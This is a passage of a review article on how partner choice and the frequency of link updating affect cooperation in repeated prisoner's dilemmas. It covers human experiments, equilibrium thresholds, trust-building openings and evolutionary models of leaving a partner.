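# Partner choice and cooperation in repeated social dilemmas, and how the frequency of choice changes the result

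## The game, the links and how cooperation is measured

Partner choice is the freedom to approach new partners, turn some down and leave others. Economists, biologists and sociologists study it through social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if nobody is. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) defines cooperation as a costly action that benefits someone else by more than it costs. A person who accepts these benefits without cooperating therefore comes out ahead. People still cooperate a good deal, partly because they meet again and can respond to each other's behaviour, and perhaps also because they can avoid those who behave badly.

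Researchers still disagree about whether cooperation lasts better when players can propose new links and cut old ones than when their partners stay fixed, and they disagree even more about how often players must be able to change links. In theory, the option to leave can either hurt or help cooperation. Players can escape punishment by moving on, as Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) point out in *Repeated games with partner choice*, but cooperators can also leave defectors.

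Four experiments with human players reached different conclusions about how the frequency of partner choice affects cooperation. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), cooperation held up only when players could change their links often. *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) reported large gains even at slow rates of change. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013), cooperation was highest at an intermediate rate. *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022) found no significant effect of speed. However, the teams used different games, paid players differently, gave them different powers over their links and did not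 all measure cooperation in the same way.

### The prisoner's dilemma

All four used some version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Gallo and colleagues' instructions to participants. Each number is what "you" earn from one partner in one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
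|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | −5 |
| You defect | 5 | −3 |
| No link between you | 0 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (−3 instead of −5). Yet two cooperators earn 3 points each, while two defectors lose 3 each. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 2 points and raises the partner's by 8.

The bottom row is the outside option, what a player earns from a pair without a link. It doesn't matter when two players can never part, and an experimenter could then add ten points to every other cell without changing their reasons to cooperate or defect. Wang and colleagues stress that the absolute size of the payoffs matters once players can cut links, because a player then compares each link with having none. In the table above, each player loses 3 points from a link between two defectors, so both would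 be better off without it. In Wang and colleagues' first set of payoffs, two defectors each earned 1 point from their link and had no reason to cut it.

Gallo and colleagues chose payoffs symmetric around zero because, they argue, players keep too many links when losses are milder and a defecting partner does little harm. A link between two cooperators adds 6 points to the group's total, a link between two defectors subtracts 6, and a mixed link adds nothing because one player gains 5 and the other loses 5.

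### Repetition and conditional cooperation

Two selfish players who meet once will both defect. If they may meet again, a player can base today's action on what the partner did yesterday. Delta (δ) is the probability that another round follows the present one. A pair reaches round *n* with probability δ to the power *n* − 1, so the points of that round are weighted by that probability. The same formula describes a game that is certain to continue between players who value a point in the next round at only δ of a point now, so delta can measure either the chance of another round or the players' patience. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013), which reanalysed the data from the experiment of Rand and colleagues, gives delta in that experiment as 0.8, which means five rounds on average.

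A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as others do. The best-known such rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. Suppose your partner plays tit-for-tat and you defect once before returning to cooperation. You gain 2 points in that round, but in the next you cooperate while your partner defects, so you earn −5 instead of 3, a loss of 8. The defection therefore pays only if delta is below a threshold set by the payoffs.

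A known last round undermines this reasoning, because nobody can respond to a defection in the final round. That weakens the case for cooperating in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Wang and colleagues note that in finitely repeated games without any special mechanism, cooperation typically starts at 50 to 60% and falls to around 10% by the end. Their games had twelve rounds. Shirado and colleagues stopped after fifteen rounds without telling participants in advance when the game would end. Gallo and colleagues played 25 rounds, after which the game had a 50% probability of stopping.

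### What partner choice is compared with

Any claim that partner choice helps needs a comparison, and researchers have used three.

In a fixed pair, the standard setting in theoretical work, two players stay together until the game ends. Retaliation is most precise here because it affects only the player who defected.

In a fixed network, each player has several partners, assigned at the start. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, participants were placed on a ring and each played with the nearest neighbours on both sides. Many models predict that cooperators will form clusters in fixed networks and do well, but Takács and colleagues conclude from experiments that a fixed structure is not enough to solve the problem of cooperation in human groups.

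Under random re-matching, players are assigned new partners by chance every round, so they can't choose a partner or count on seeing one again. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed games in which 400 people played either on a fixed square lattice or with neighbours that changed after each interaction. Rand and colleagues also used both a fixed network and a randomly shuffled one, and cooperation declined in both.

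How to interpret a gain in cooperation depends on the baseline. Players who choose their partners may cooperate more than randomly re-matched players only because they meet the same people again, which would also happen in fixed pairs. A gain over a fixed network is better evidence for an effect of choice itself, but part of that gain could arise because retaliation is harder with several partners at once.

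### Who may make a link, and with whom

The experiments differ in who selects the pair whose link may change, whether both players must agree to a new link, what players can see of one another's past, and how often links may change. This frequency, the updating rate, is usually given as the share of all pairs open to change in each round.

| | Who selects the pair | Who decides on a new link | Past actions shown | Updating rate |
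|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | Computer | One of the two, alone | The other's last action | 10% or 30% of pairs each round |
| Wang and colleagues | Player | Both | Last five rounds, all players | Up to 1, 3, 5 or 23 changes per player, every 1, 3 or 6 rounds |
| Shirado and colleagues | Computer | One of the two, alone | The other's last action | Nine rates from 0 to 100% of pairs each round |
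| Gallo and colleagues | Computer | Both | Last five actions | 9% or 50% of pairs each round |

In all four, a player can cut a link without the partner's agreement.

The rates in the last column are hard to compare, because a change does more when a player chooses it than when the computer picks the pair at random. Gallo and colleagues had groups of 12, which makes 66 possible pairs, and in their slow condition the computer opened six of them to change each round, or about 9%. Any given pair therefore came up about once in eleven rounds, so a cooperator could wait a long time for the chance to cut a link with a defector. Wang and colleagues had groups of 24, or 276 possible pairs. When each player could make one change per round, at most 24 pairs changed, which is also about 9%. But each player chose which link to change, and could drop a defector in the next round.

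Consent matters most to cooperators, because it lets them refuse links with defectors. Where one player can form a link alone, a defector who gets the chance can link to a cooperator, who then has to wait for an opportunity to cut the link. Shirado and colleagues expected that requiring consent would probably have changed their results. They left it out because most of the theories they wanted to test assume one-sided choice, and because asking for approval of every proposal slows the game until participants drop out. Wardil and Hauert (2016), in *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks*, single out the same rule when they compare Wang and colleagues, who found that cooperation rose steadily with the frequency of choice, with Shirado and colleagues, who found that it peaked at an intermediate frequency. In the game of Wang and colleagues, which required consent, a rejected proposal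 used up one of the player's changes for that turn, so it made sense to approach only people who were likely to accept.

How well people can choose between partners depends on what they know about them. Someone who sees five of a player's past actions can tell a habitual defector from a player who defected once, which is impossible from the last action alone. Graser and colleagues give players in their model no information about a new partner, to isolate what leaving can do without reputation. Visibility may even reverse the effect of partner choice. In the model of *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, the freedom to switch usually raises cooperation that others can see and lowers cooperation that nobody sees, because people have less at stake in a partner they can replace.

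### One action for all partners

Most network experiments require a player to take the same action towards every partner in a round, and this restriction has large consequences. Gallo and colleagues defend it as standard practice, since without it the network would break down into separate two-player games. Shirado and colleagues also used it and acknowledged that it makes cooperation harder to maintain.

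Four players, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, are all linked to one another. Ann, Ben and Cal cooperate and Dee defects. Ann earns 3 from Ben, 3 from Cal and −5 from Dee, for a total of 1 point, while Dee earns 15. Ann wants to retaliate against Dee. In a fixed pair, she could defect in the next round and harm only Dee, but here her defection applies to all three partners. If the others act as before, Dee gets −3 from Ann instead of 5, a loss of 8 points, but Ben and Cal also lose 8 each. Two thirds of the damage therefore falls on partners who cooperated. Ben and Cal see only that Ann has defected. They may think she is like Dee and defect themselves, and then defection spreads through the group.

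Cutting the link to Dee avoids all this. Ann's earnings rise from 1 to 6, Dee's fall from 15 to 10, and nothing changes for Ben and Cal. Gallo and colleagues call this "network punishment", a term that also covers refusing a link to a defector. They call retaliation by defecting "action punishment". With these payoffs, action punishment would take more from Dee (8 points instead of 5), but Ann cannot direct it at Dee alone.

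Some experiments let participants act differently toward each partner. Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, had participants play an independent repeated game with each partner, and Wardil and Hauert let participants decide one by one whom to help. Requiring the same action toward every partner may account for a good part of the advantage that changeable links have over fixed ones. In the experiment reported in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, fixed networks did as well as changeable ones once people could treat each partner separately. Even then, handling several partners is still harder than handling one. Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, had 316 students play either one repeated game or two at the same time, with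 a free choice in each, and those with two games cooperated less.

### Three ways to count cooperation

Wang et al. and Shirado et al. report the simplest measure, the share of players who cooperate in a round. Gallo et al. report the share of all possible pairs that are linked and in which both players cooperate. They also report welfare, the group's total points. Here are the three measures for Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, who form six possible pairs.

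| Situation | Share of players cooperating | Share of pairs linked and cooperating | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six links; only Dee defects | 0.75 | 3 of 6 = 0.50 | 18 |
| Only the links Ann–Ben and Cal–Dee; all cooperate | 1.00 | 2 of 6 = 0.33 | 12 |
| All six links; Cal and Dee defect | 0.50 | 1 of 6 = 0.17 | 0 |
| As above, without the link Cal–Dee | 0.50 | 1 of 6 = 0.17 | 6 |

From the first row to the second, the share of players who cooperate rises from three quarters to 100%, but the share of cooperating pairs and the total points both fall by a third. The group in the second row has lost four of its links, perhaps in earlier conflicts, and with them most of its chances to cooperate. The last two rows differ only in total points, because two defectors are no longer linked, which saves each of them 3 points.

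The count of players is also slightly ambiguous. In Gallo and colleagues' game, a player with no links has no action to take, so she is neither a cooperator nor a defector, but her missing links still lower the share of pairs.

The gap between the measures is large in real data. In the slow condition of Gallo and colleagues, when every action was carried out as chosen, the share of cooperating pairs averaged 0.255, while their figures for individual players in the same rounds work out at about 0.60 cooperating. If 60% of players cooperate, both members of a pair will do so about 36% of the time. The average player had links to 7.5 of the 11 others, or 68%, and multiplying the two percentages gives 0.24, close to the measured share. In the experiment of Shirado and colleagues, 65% of players cooperated in the first round. Cooperation would seem far lower in Gallo and colleagues' experiment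 if that rate were compared with 0.255, but most of the difference would come from the measures.

The choice of measure explains less of the dispute about speed, because Gallo and colleagues report the same results whether they count cooperating players or cooperating pairs.

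## The theory of leaving a partner, from the 1980s to now

Whether the prospect of losing a link keeps a player cooperating depends on what that player can expect afterwards. Suppose Ann and Dee are now a pair with no other links and the same payoffs as before. Ann cooperates until Dee defects. Dee cares only about her own points and discounts each later round by delta. Whether Dee should defect depends on how Ann can respond and whom Dee can turn to next.

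### Four rules and what each one requires

Suppose first that the two can never part, and that Ann answers a defection by defecting in every later round, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. If Dee always cooperates, she earns 3 points a round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If she defects, she earns 5 once and then at best −3 a round, because cooperating with a defector would cost her 5. Cooperation pays when

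3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 − 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25.

Suppose instead that Ann cuts the link for good if Dee defects, and Dee has nobody else to play with. Dee then earns 5 once from defecting and 0 from then on. She cooperates if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4. Losing the link is a weaker threat than permanent retaliation, because it leaves Dee with 0 per round rather than −3.

Ann can hold Dee to −3 only while Dee cannot leave. Once either player may end the pair, Dee will leave rather than accept less than she can get elsewhere. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) conclude from this that no punishment works better than leaving when players are free to go. The threshold of 0.25 therefore cannot be reached in a game with free exit and an outside option of 0.

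The ranking also depends on the payoffs. Wang and colleagues' first set of payoffs made even a link between two defectors worth keeping, so losing the link was the harsher outcome. If a player without a link earns *x* points a round, the threshold becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − *x*). With *x* = 2 it is 0.67, and with *x* = 3 or more no delta is high enough. *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, by Khodarinova and Webb, found that the freedom to end an association helps cooperation if the payoff from living alone is neither too high nor too low. The lower limit makes sense because a player who would do worse alone than with a defector has no reason to carry out a threat to leave.

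The result is different if Dee can find a new partner in the very next round, and this partner knows nothing of her past and trusts her. She then earns 5 in every round by defecting and moving on, against 3 by cooperating. Defecting earns her more at every delta, because greater patience raises the value of both plans in the same proportion.

Finally, suppose that Ann can cut the link only when an opportunity comes up, with probability *p* in each round. This is roughly the situation in the experiments where a computer decides which pairs may change. Two assumptions keep the sum simple: Ann goes on cooperating until she can cut, and Dee does not replace the link she loses. Since Ann will leave at the first chance anyway, Dee does best to defect in every round. The link survives a round with probability 1 − *p*, so the value *V* of defecting satisfies *V* = 5 + δ(1 − *p*)*V*, which gives *V*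 = 5/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)). Setting this against 3/(1 − δ) and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)(1 − δ)/(3δ).

| Delta | Average length of the game | Lowest *p* that sustains cooperation | Average rounds a defector keeps the link at that *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 rounds | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 0.667 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 0.167 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.074 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 rounds | 0.035 | 12 |

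At a delta of 0.9, Dee earns 30 points by cooperating for ten rounds. She also earns 30 by defecting for six, so Ann must on average leave before the sixth round ends. Ann can be slow to leave in a long game but must be able to leave almost at once in a short one. The threshold stays the same if Dee has several partners like Ann, because her totals from cooperating and defecting both grow with the number of partners.

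This table does not apply directly to the experiment of Rand and colleagues, because the payoffs were different and only one member of each pair made the decision. The threshold of 0.167 at their delta of 0.8 does lie between the slow rate of 10% and the faster rate of 30%, the only rate at which cooperation held up. But if the member who decides is picked at random, a rate of 30% gives the wronged player an opportunity in only 15% of rounds, which is below the threshold.

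Both assumptions also matter. If Ann defected while she waited, Dee would earn less and a lower *p* would be enough. But patient cooperation is often the more natural assumption in a network where Ann must treat all partners alike. Replacement raises Dee's earnings. If she can immediately replace each lost partner with another trusting one, she earns 5 a round whatever the value of *p*.

### Starting with mistrust

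Economists have mostly studied the case where a defector can leave for a new partner. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) gives the fullest treatment. In its model, a very large population plays in pairs, and after each round a pair continues only if both partners choose to stay. Anyone without a partner is matched with a new one at random, and neither knows what the other did before. The model fits workers who shirk, quit and find a new employer, and borrowers who default and move to another city.

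Their first result generalises what happened with Dee. If everyone cooperates in the first round with a new partner, a player who defects and leaves every time earns the highest possible payoff in every round. So in any equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, at least some players must defect in the first round of a partnership. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both open with cooperation, so neither can be an equilibrium if everyone plays it.

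The simplest remedy is for everyone to defect at first. Suppose that new partners always defect against each other for one round, stay together, and cooperate from the second round on. Either of them leaves if the other departs from this plan. Dee, now in a cooperating pair, gains 2 points by defecting (5 instead of 3). She then has to start again with a stranger, which costs her 6 points in the next round (−3 instead of 3). So she stays honest if 6δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/3. With *T* opening rounds of mutual defection, she loses 6 points in each of the next *T* rounds, and the condition becomes

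2 ≤ 6(δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*).

This is Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's condition for the running example's payoffs, with delta as the chance that a pair survives another round. As *T* grows, the threshold falls towards 0.25, the value for a fixed pair with permanent retaliation, but it stays above 0.25 at any finite *T*, so players need more patience when they can leave. The more patient they are, the shorter the opening phase can be.

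Economists call these opening rounds "trust-building", although Graser and colleagues remark that the label fits badly because trust comes from staying after a defection, not from the defection itself. Computer scientists who study the same problem call them "hazing".

The model assumes that players always have a partner, but in practice a player could stay unlinked and earn 0. With the running example's payoffs, a player loses 3 points in the opening round of defection, so joining a partnership is worth −3 + 3δ/(1 − δ), which is positive only if δ is above 1/2. For δ between 1/3 and 1/2, the plan would deter defectors, but players would do better to stay unlinked.

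With more than two actions, partners can build up cooperation in steps. Berker and Conitzer give an example with three actions. Each player earns 4 if both choose the first action, 5 if both choose the second, and 8 if both choose the third. The first action is always the best reply, and it earns 11 against the second and 14 against the third. Very patient players who want to reach 8 can play the first action once, the second once, and then the third forever. A player who cheats in every second round and restarts with a new partner alternates between 4 and 11, which averages 7.5, less than 8. Cheating later gains 6 once, then loses 4 + 3 = 7 during the restart. If partners skip the middle step, a cheat alternates between 4 and 14 and averages 9, so the plan fails. If they repeat the middle step more often than necessary, the plan holds, but they earn less.

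Berker and Conitzer proved that the best plan always consists of a finite opening phase followed by one action forever. They also proved that finding the opening phase that gives up the least payoff is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast on every large game, though theirs were fast in practice. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) extended the analysis to partners who play different roles, where the same pair of actions can require a longer opening for one player than for the other.

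### Why partners do not skip the opening

A weakness of trust-building is that two new partners would both be better off if they agreed to skip it and cooperate at once. Neither would gain by defecting and starting again elsewhere, as long as every other pair still insists on trust-building. But if every pair skips it, defectors can exploit one partner after another.

Two papers from 1996 use uncertainty about a new partner to explain why people would accept low payoffs at the start of a relationship. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes these low payoffs as a "bond" that each partner posts. Newly matched players have no incentive to skip it if they are uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, assume that some people are myopic and always cheat.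 Someone who wants a lasting relationship then has her own reason to begin cautiously, because a small stake reveals the cheats while limiting her losses.

Ghosh and Ray returned to the problem in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (2023), asking whether each pair's wish to do the best it can still damages the wider norm. They found that if there are enough myopic people for such a norm to exist, the best norm that society can keep up without any information about the past is also one that no pair wants to change. In a population of identical, patient players, however, pairs are again tempted to skip the opening.

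Ghosh and Ray also gather evidence that business relationships in poorer countries often start small. Lenders in a Pakistani district gave new clients a "testing loan" first, and studies in Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar found that older relationships had better terms. When political violence disrupted the Kenyan rose trade, exporters cut deliveries less to the buyers they had known longest. These observations fit the theory, but they would also be expected if lenders were learning about their clients over time.

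Wasteful gifts at the start of a partnership can replace the opening defections, an idea Carmichael and MacLeod developed in 1997. In the running game, suppose each partner gives up *k* points to provide a gift that is useless to the other. A defector gains 2 points now but must provide another gift in the next round, so the gift deters her if δ*k* ≥ 2. At a delta of 0.9, *k* must be at least about 2.2. The gifts must be wasteful because if they were worth as much to the receiver as to the giver, exchanging them would leave neither partner worse off.

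### Scarce partners and visible records

A defector also has less to gain by leaving if new partners are hard to find. The same idea appears in theories of unemployment, in which workers do not shirk because they might not find another job if they lost theirs. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that the difficulty of finding a new partner can support cooperation from the first round, without an opening phase.

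The running payoffs show how scarce partners must be for Dee to cooperate. Suppose that in each round a player without a partner has probability *u* of failing to find one and earning 0, and that all partners trust newcomers and leave after a defection. Dee then cooperates if δ*u* ≥ 0.4. At *u* = 1 she never finds a new partner, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 0.4, the threshold for a permanent loss of the link. At *u* = 0 she finds one immediately, and cooperation fails at every δ. For her to cooperate, *u* must be at least 44% when δ is 0.9 and at least 50% when δ is 0.8.

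When new partners are scarce, someone whose partner dies or moves away waits just as long for another as someone who cheated. If people can see each other's past actions, they can refuse defectors and accept everyone else. For a defector, being refused has the same effect as finding no one available, so the condition δ*u* ≥ 0.4 still applies, with *u* now the chance that she finds no one who accepts her in a round. This helps explain why the experiments that show participants several past actions might produce more cooperation than theory predicts for people who know nothing about each other's past.

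Records need not be complete or even reliable to be useful. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki let partners who have reached the cooperative phase write each other reference letters whose content nobody can check. Having a letter still shortens the opening phase with the next partner, because only a player who got through an earlier opening phase can have one. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that cooperation in large groups with a few "bad apples" depends on communication. If all players are rational, each victim of a defection can respond by defecting against others, so defection spreads without communication. This contagion can deter cheating in a finite group, but in a very large population one defector hardly affects the pool.

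Links that accumulate have a similar effect to scarce partners. In the model of Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica (2013), players in a large anonymous network form and lose many links over time. Cooperators slowly gain many profitable partners, while defectors end up with few, even though nobody spreads information about defectors. A defector can always find a new partner, but one new link does not replace a network that took a long time to build.

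### Leaving as a strategy

Other researchers put simple rules into a population and watched which ones spread, instead of looking for equilibria. Schuessler's *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity* (1989) is an early example, in the style of the computer tournaments that had made tit-for-tat famous. Aktipis took up the idea in *Know When to Walk Away* (2004) and later named the rule Walk Away. A player following it stays with a partner who cooperates and leaves one who defects, which requires no retaliation and almost no memory. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and Let Leave*, call this response "conditional dissociation" and link its success to sorting.

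A small example with the same payoffs as before shows why this success doesn't contradict the result that universal cooperation from the first round cannot last. Suppose there are only two types of player. Leavers cooperate and leave anyone who defects. Defectors always defect, and they also leave each other because their link has a payoff of −3. Anyone without a partner gets a new one at random in the next round, and each pair of leavers has a 10% chance of breaking up by accident in each round.

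Let *x* be the share of leavers among the people looking for a partner. A leaver meets another leaver with probability *x* and earns 3 points a round for ten rounds on average. Otherwise she meets a defector and loses 5 in a single round. Her average per round is therefore

(30*x* − 5(1 − *x*)) / (10*x* + (1 − *x*)).

A defector's matches all last one round, so she earns 5*x* − 3(1 − *x*) a round on average, where *x* is the share of leavers among those looking for a partner. When *x* is 0.5, leavers earn about 2.3 points a round and defectors earn 1. When *x* is 0.9, leavers earn 2.9 and defectors earn 4.2. The two types do equally well when *x* is about 0.04 or 0.71. Between these values, leavers earn more and spread. Above 0.71, defectors meet leavers so often that they earn more and spread instead. The population therefore settles where *x* is about 0.71, provided that *x* first gets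 above 0.04.

At that point leavers make up about 95% of the population but only 71% of the people looking for a partner, because contented pairs do not search. A leaver's partner is another leaver about 96% of the time, while a defector's partner is a leaver only 71% of the time. This sorting arises even though nobody knows anything about a stranger. Leaving also becomes risky for would-be cheats, because the people looking for partners include a smaller share of leavers than the population does. In this example a leaver in an established pair would lose by defecting.

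In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) mention an earlier model that also has a stable mix of cooperators and defectors when pairs survive only if both cooperate. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara found a related mix among strategies that can respond to any history. In their numerical example, a player gets 55 when both cooperate, 60 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 when both defect and −1 for cooperating with a defector. About 88% of the players in the pool cooperate from the start, and the others defect in the first round with a new partner and then cooperate. Everyone earns about 54 points a round on average, compared with just under 50 if everyone opened with a defection. The late cooperators exploit the early ones once per match, but they also make new partnerships risky, which gives everyone else a reason to keep their current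 partner. A population of only early cooperators would earn more, but it would not last.

In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022), players can sit out rounds and return to the same partner instead of finding a new one. Sitting out gives them a safe income, which plays the same role as the outside option of 0 in the running game, and avoids a run of mutual retaliation. Simulations with this option led to almost full cooperation.

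### Does the option to leave help on balance?

To measure the net effect of the freedom to leave, Graser and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players. Each strategy was built from a small set of states, and in each state the player cooperated, defected or, in one version of the game, left. Mutations could produce almost any strategy. Cooperating cost 1 point and gave the partner between 1 and 6. If neither partner left, the pair stayed together for another round with a probability that ranged from 0.01 to 0.95.

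Averaged over all these settings, cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave, and it was not lower in any setting. The consistent direction is a stronger result than the exact figure. The figure means little because, as Graser and colleagues point out, it would have been larger if they had stopped at a benefit of 5 and smaller if they had gone on to 7.

Part of the explanation is sorting. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both defect once and then cooperate. One punishes a later defection by defecting forever, and the other by leaving. When defectors are very rare, retaliation works better against them, because it ties a defector to one partner and holds her to the payoff of mutual defection, while leaving frees her to exploit someone else. When defectors are more common, those who have been left mostly meet one another in the pool, and their earnings drop. For an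 individual cooperator, however, leaving is the better response unless the pool is so full of defectors that the next partner will probably be one too. Graser and colleagues proved that cooperation is already declining by that point, so wherever cooperation ends up winning, players who leave earn more than those who retaliate.

The option to leave also helps populations recover from defection. In these simulations no state lasts forever. In a cooperative population, players who have lost the ability to punish do as well as everyone else, so they can become more common by chance until defectors take over. Without the option to leave, cooperation returns only if some players happen to answer cooperation with cooperation and partnerships last long enough to reward the first player who tries it. With the option, cooperation can also return another way. Defectors who leave after every round do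 as well as other defectors and can become common by chance. A player who defects once, stays, and cooperates with anyone who also stayed then has an advantage, even if partnerships tend to be short. Populations with the option therefore spent less time in universal defection.

This comparison is with fixed pairs, the hardest baseline for partner choice to beat, and the lack of information about strangers should make leaving even less useful. On the other hand, everyone has one partner at a time and finds a new one immediately, and nobody makes mistakes. Models in which players have many links at once, and in which it matters how fast links change, developed separately in evolutionary biology and physics.

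Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, asked whether a population would find the best plan. Each player follows a fixed sequence of actions and starts again whenever the partner's action differs from her own. More successful sequences spread through the population. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, very patient players need at least two opening defections. If there is only one, a player who defects in the second round earns 1 and 5 in turn, an average of 3, which is no worse than cooperating forever. Players with the running payoffs need only one, because mutual defection hurts more relative to the gain from cheating.

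For sequences of seven actions, the formula of Russell, Leung and Turrini gives 17 stable plans, of which one is constant defection and the other 16 end in lasting cooperation. In simulations from 100,000 random starting populations, the plans that attracted the most populations had longer opening phases than necessary before lasting cooperation began. The most efficient plan attracted fewer populations as the sequences grew longer, because a player who cooperates early loses to every player still defecting.

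They also let partnerships restart by accident with probability ε, even when both partners had kept to the plan. Each accident sends a cooperating pair back to the opening defections, so established cooperation is worth less. Even very patient players can then sustain cooperation only if ε is below (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, or below 0.75 with the running payoffs. Without accidents, almost no starting populations end up at constant defection once sequences are long and players patient enough, but with accidents the share that does so does not shrink to zero, however long the sequences become.

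## The first experiments, chosen partners against fixed and random pairs

Players who can choose their partners tend to stay with good ones, so a gain over random re-matching may come partly from longer relationships. Comparing chosen partners with fixed pairs comes closer to testing the effect of choice alone.

Experimenters have compared chosen partners with both fixed and random pairs in two-person games. In all of these games, players who could choose their partners could choose again every round, so the frequency of choice did not vary.

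### How much people gain from meeting again

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, measured the effect of longer relationships without partner choice. Students at the University of Pittsburgh earned 20 cents each when both cooperated and 10 cents each when both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 30 cents, and the cooperator got nothing. After every round the game continued with a probability of 0.9, so games lasted ten rounds on average, and then a new game began. In some sessions two players stayed together for a whole game, while in others the computer drew new pairs every round from the 14 people in the room.

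Cooperation started at about the same level in both groups, 48% in fixed pairs and 43% in random pairs. In the second half of the sessions it was 63% in fixed pairs and 4.5% in random pairs. Over all rounds, players cooperated 55% of the time in fixed pairs and 7.5% in random pairs. Duffy and Ochs also switched the pairing rule in the middle of some sessions. Groups that had cooperated in fixed pairs largely stopped when the computer began to reshuffle them, and groups that had stopped cooperating in random pairs quickly started again in fixed ones.

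In theory, the fear that one defection would spread through the whole group could have kept random pairs cooperating. Duffy and Ochs calculated that this threat could support full cooperation in their game in groups of up to 30. In the experiments, it did not do so in groups of 14 or even six.

The players' own plans help explain why. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked each player how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate before she would cooperate too. In each session, between three and seven of the 14 players would never cooperate. The others typically wanted at least eight cooperators, which is hard to reach when up to half of the group always defects.

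Information about partners did little on its own to increase cooperation, which still averaged less than 20% when players learned what their new partner had done in the previous round. Players could use this information to defect against a defector, but not to avoid one.

### Chosen partners against random ones

Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2016), in *Reciprocity Evolving*, let students at the University of Bergen choose their partners by mutual consent. Each player received 20 units per round and decided how many to put into a joint account with her partner. Each unit in the account returned 0.7 units to each partner. If both put in everything, each ended with 28 units, compared with 20 if neither put in anything. If one put in everything and the other nothing, the first ended with 14 and the second with 34. These extremes form a prisoner's dilemma, but players could also contribute only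 some of their units.

The students played 30 rounds in groups of eight. In some groups, each player typed the number of the partner she wanted at the start of every round. Two players who had typed each other's number played together, and the computer paired the rest at random. In the comparison groups, the computer made all the pairs at random, so a player had a one in seven chance of meeting the same person again in the next round.

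Players in random pairs contributed about 42% of their units on average, and players who could choose their partners contributed about 56%. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive (one-sided p = 0.057), because each condition had only four groups. With so few groups, the p-value could not fall below 0.014 even if every group with choice contributed more than every group without it.

Much of the gain seems to come from lasting partnerships. Players who were in a mutually chosen pair at the end had kept their partner 84% of the time in the last ten rounds. Players with a choice also responded much more strongly to what their partner contributed in the previous round. Once Strømland and colleagues allowed for this response in their statistical model, choice had no separate effect. In the last round, when there was no future relationship to protect, players in the two conditions contributed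 about the same.

However, players with a choice contributed 12 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone had a lasting partner. They may have wanted to make a good impression on future partners. But people in fixed pairs also have a reason to contribute early, so even this gain may not come from choice itself.

In other groups, the eight players could chat after every round. Chat raised contributions by 28 percentage points compared with random pairs who couldn't chat, twice as much as choice did. Players with both chat and choice did about as well as those with chat alone, perhaps because the group was small enough for everyone to reach an agreement.

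In *It pays to be nice*, a follow-up from Bergen, Serdarevic, Strømland and Tjøtta studied who benefits from choice. They first had students say how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by a partner, in a game played only once. They classified students as cooperators if they would contribute a lot in any case or roughly match their partner, and as free riders if they would contribute little whatever the partner did. The students then played 20 rounds in groups of five or nine, with chosen or random partners. Because the groups were odd-sized, one player in each was left over every round and earned nothing. Two partners who both contributed nothing earned 10 units each, so being left out was worse than mutual defection.

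The figures below are average earnings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Cooperators, random partners | Cooperators, chosen partners | Free riders, random partners | Free riders, chosen partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five, reminder of all own past rounds | 50 | 71 | 95 | 23 |
| Groups of nine, reminder of all own past rounds | 56 | 67 | 76 | 54 |
| Groups of nine, reminder of the current round only | 47 | 76 | 89 | 74 |

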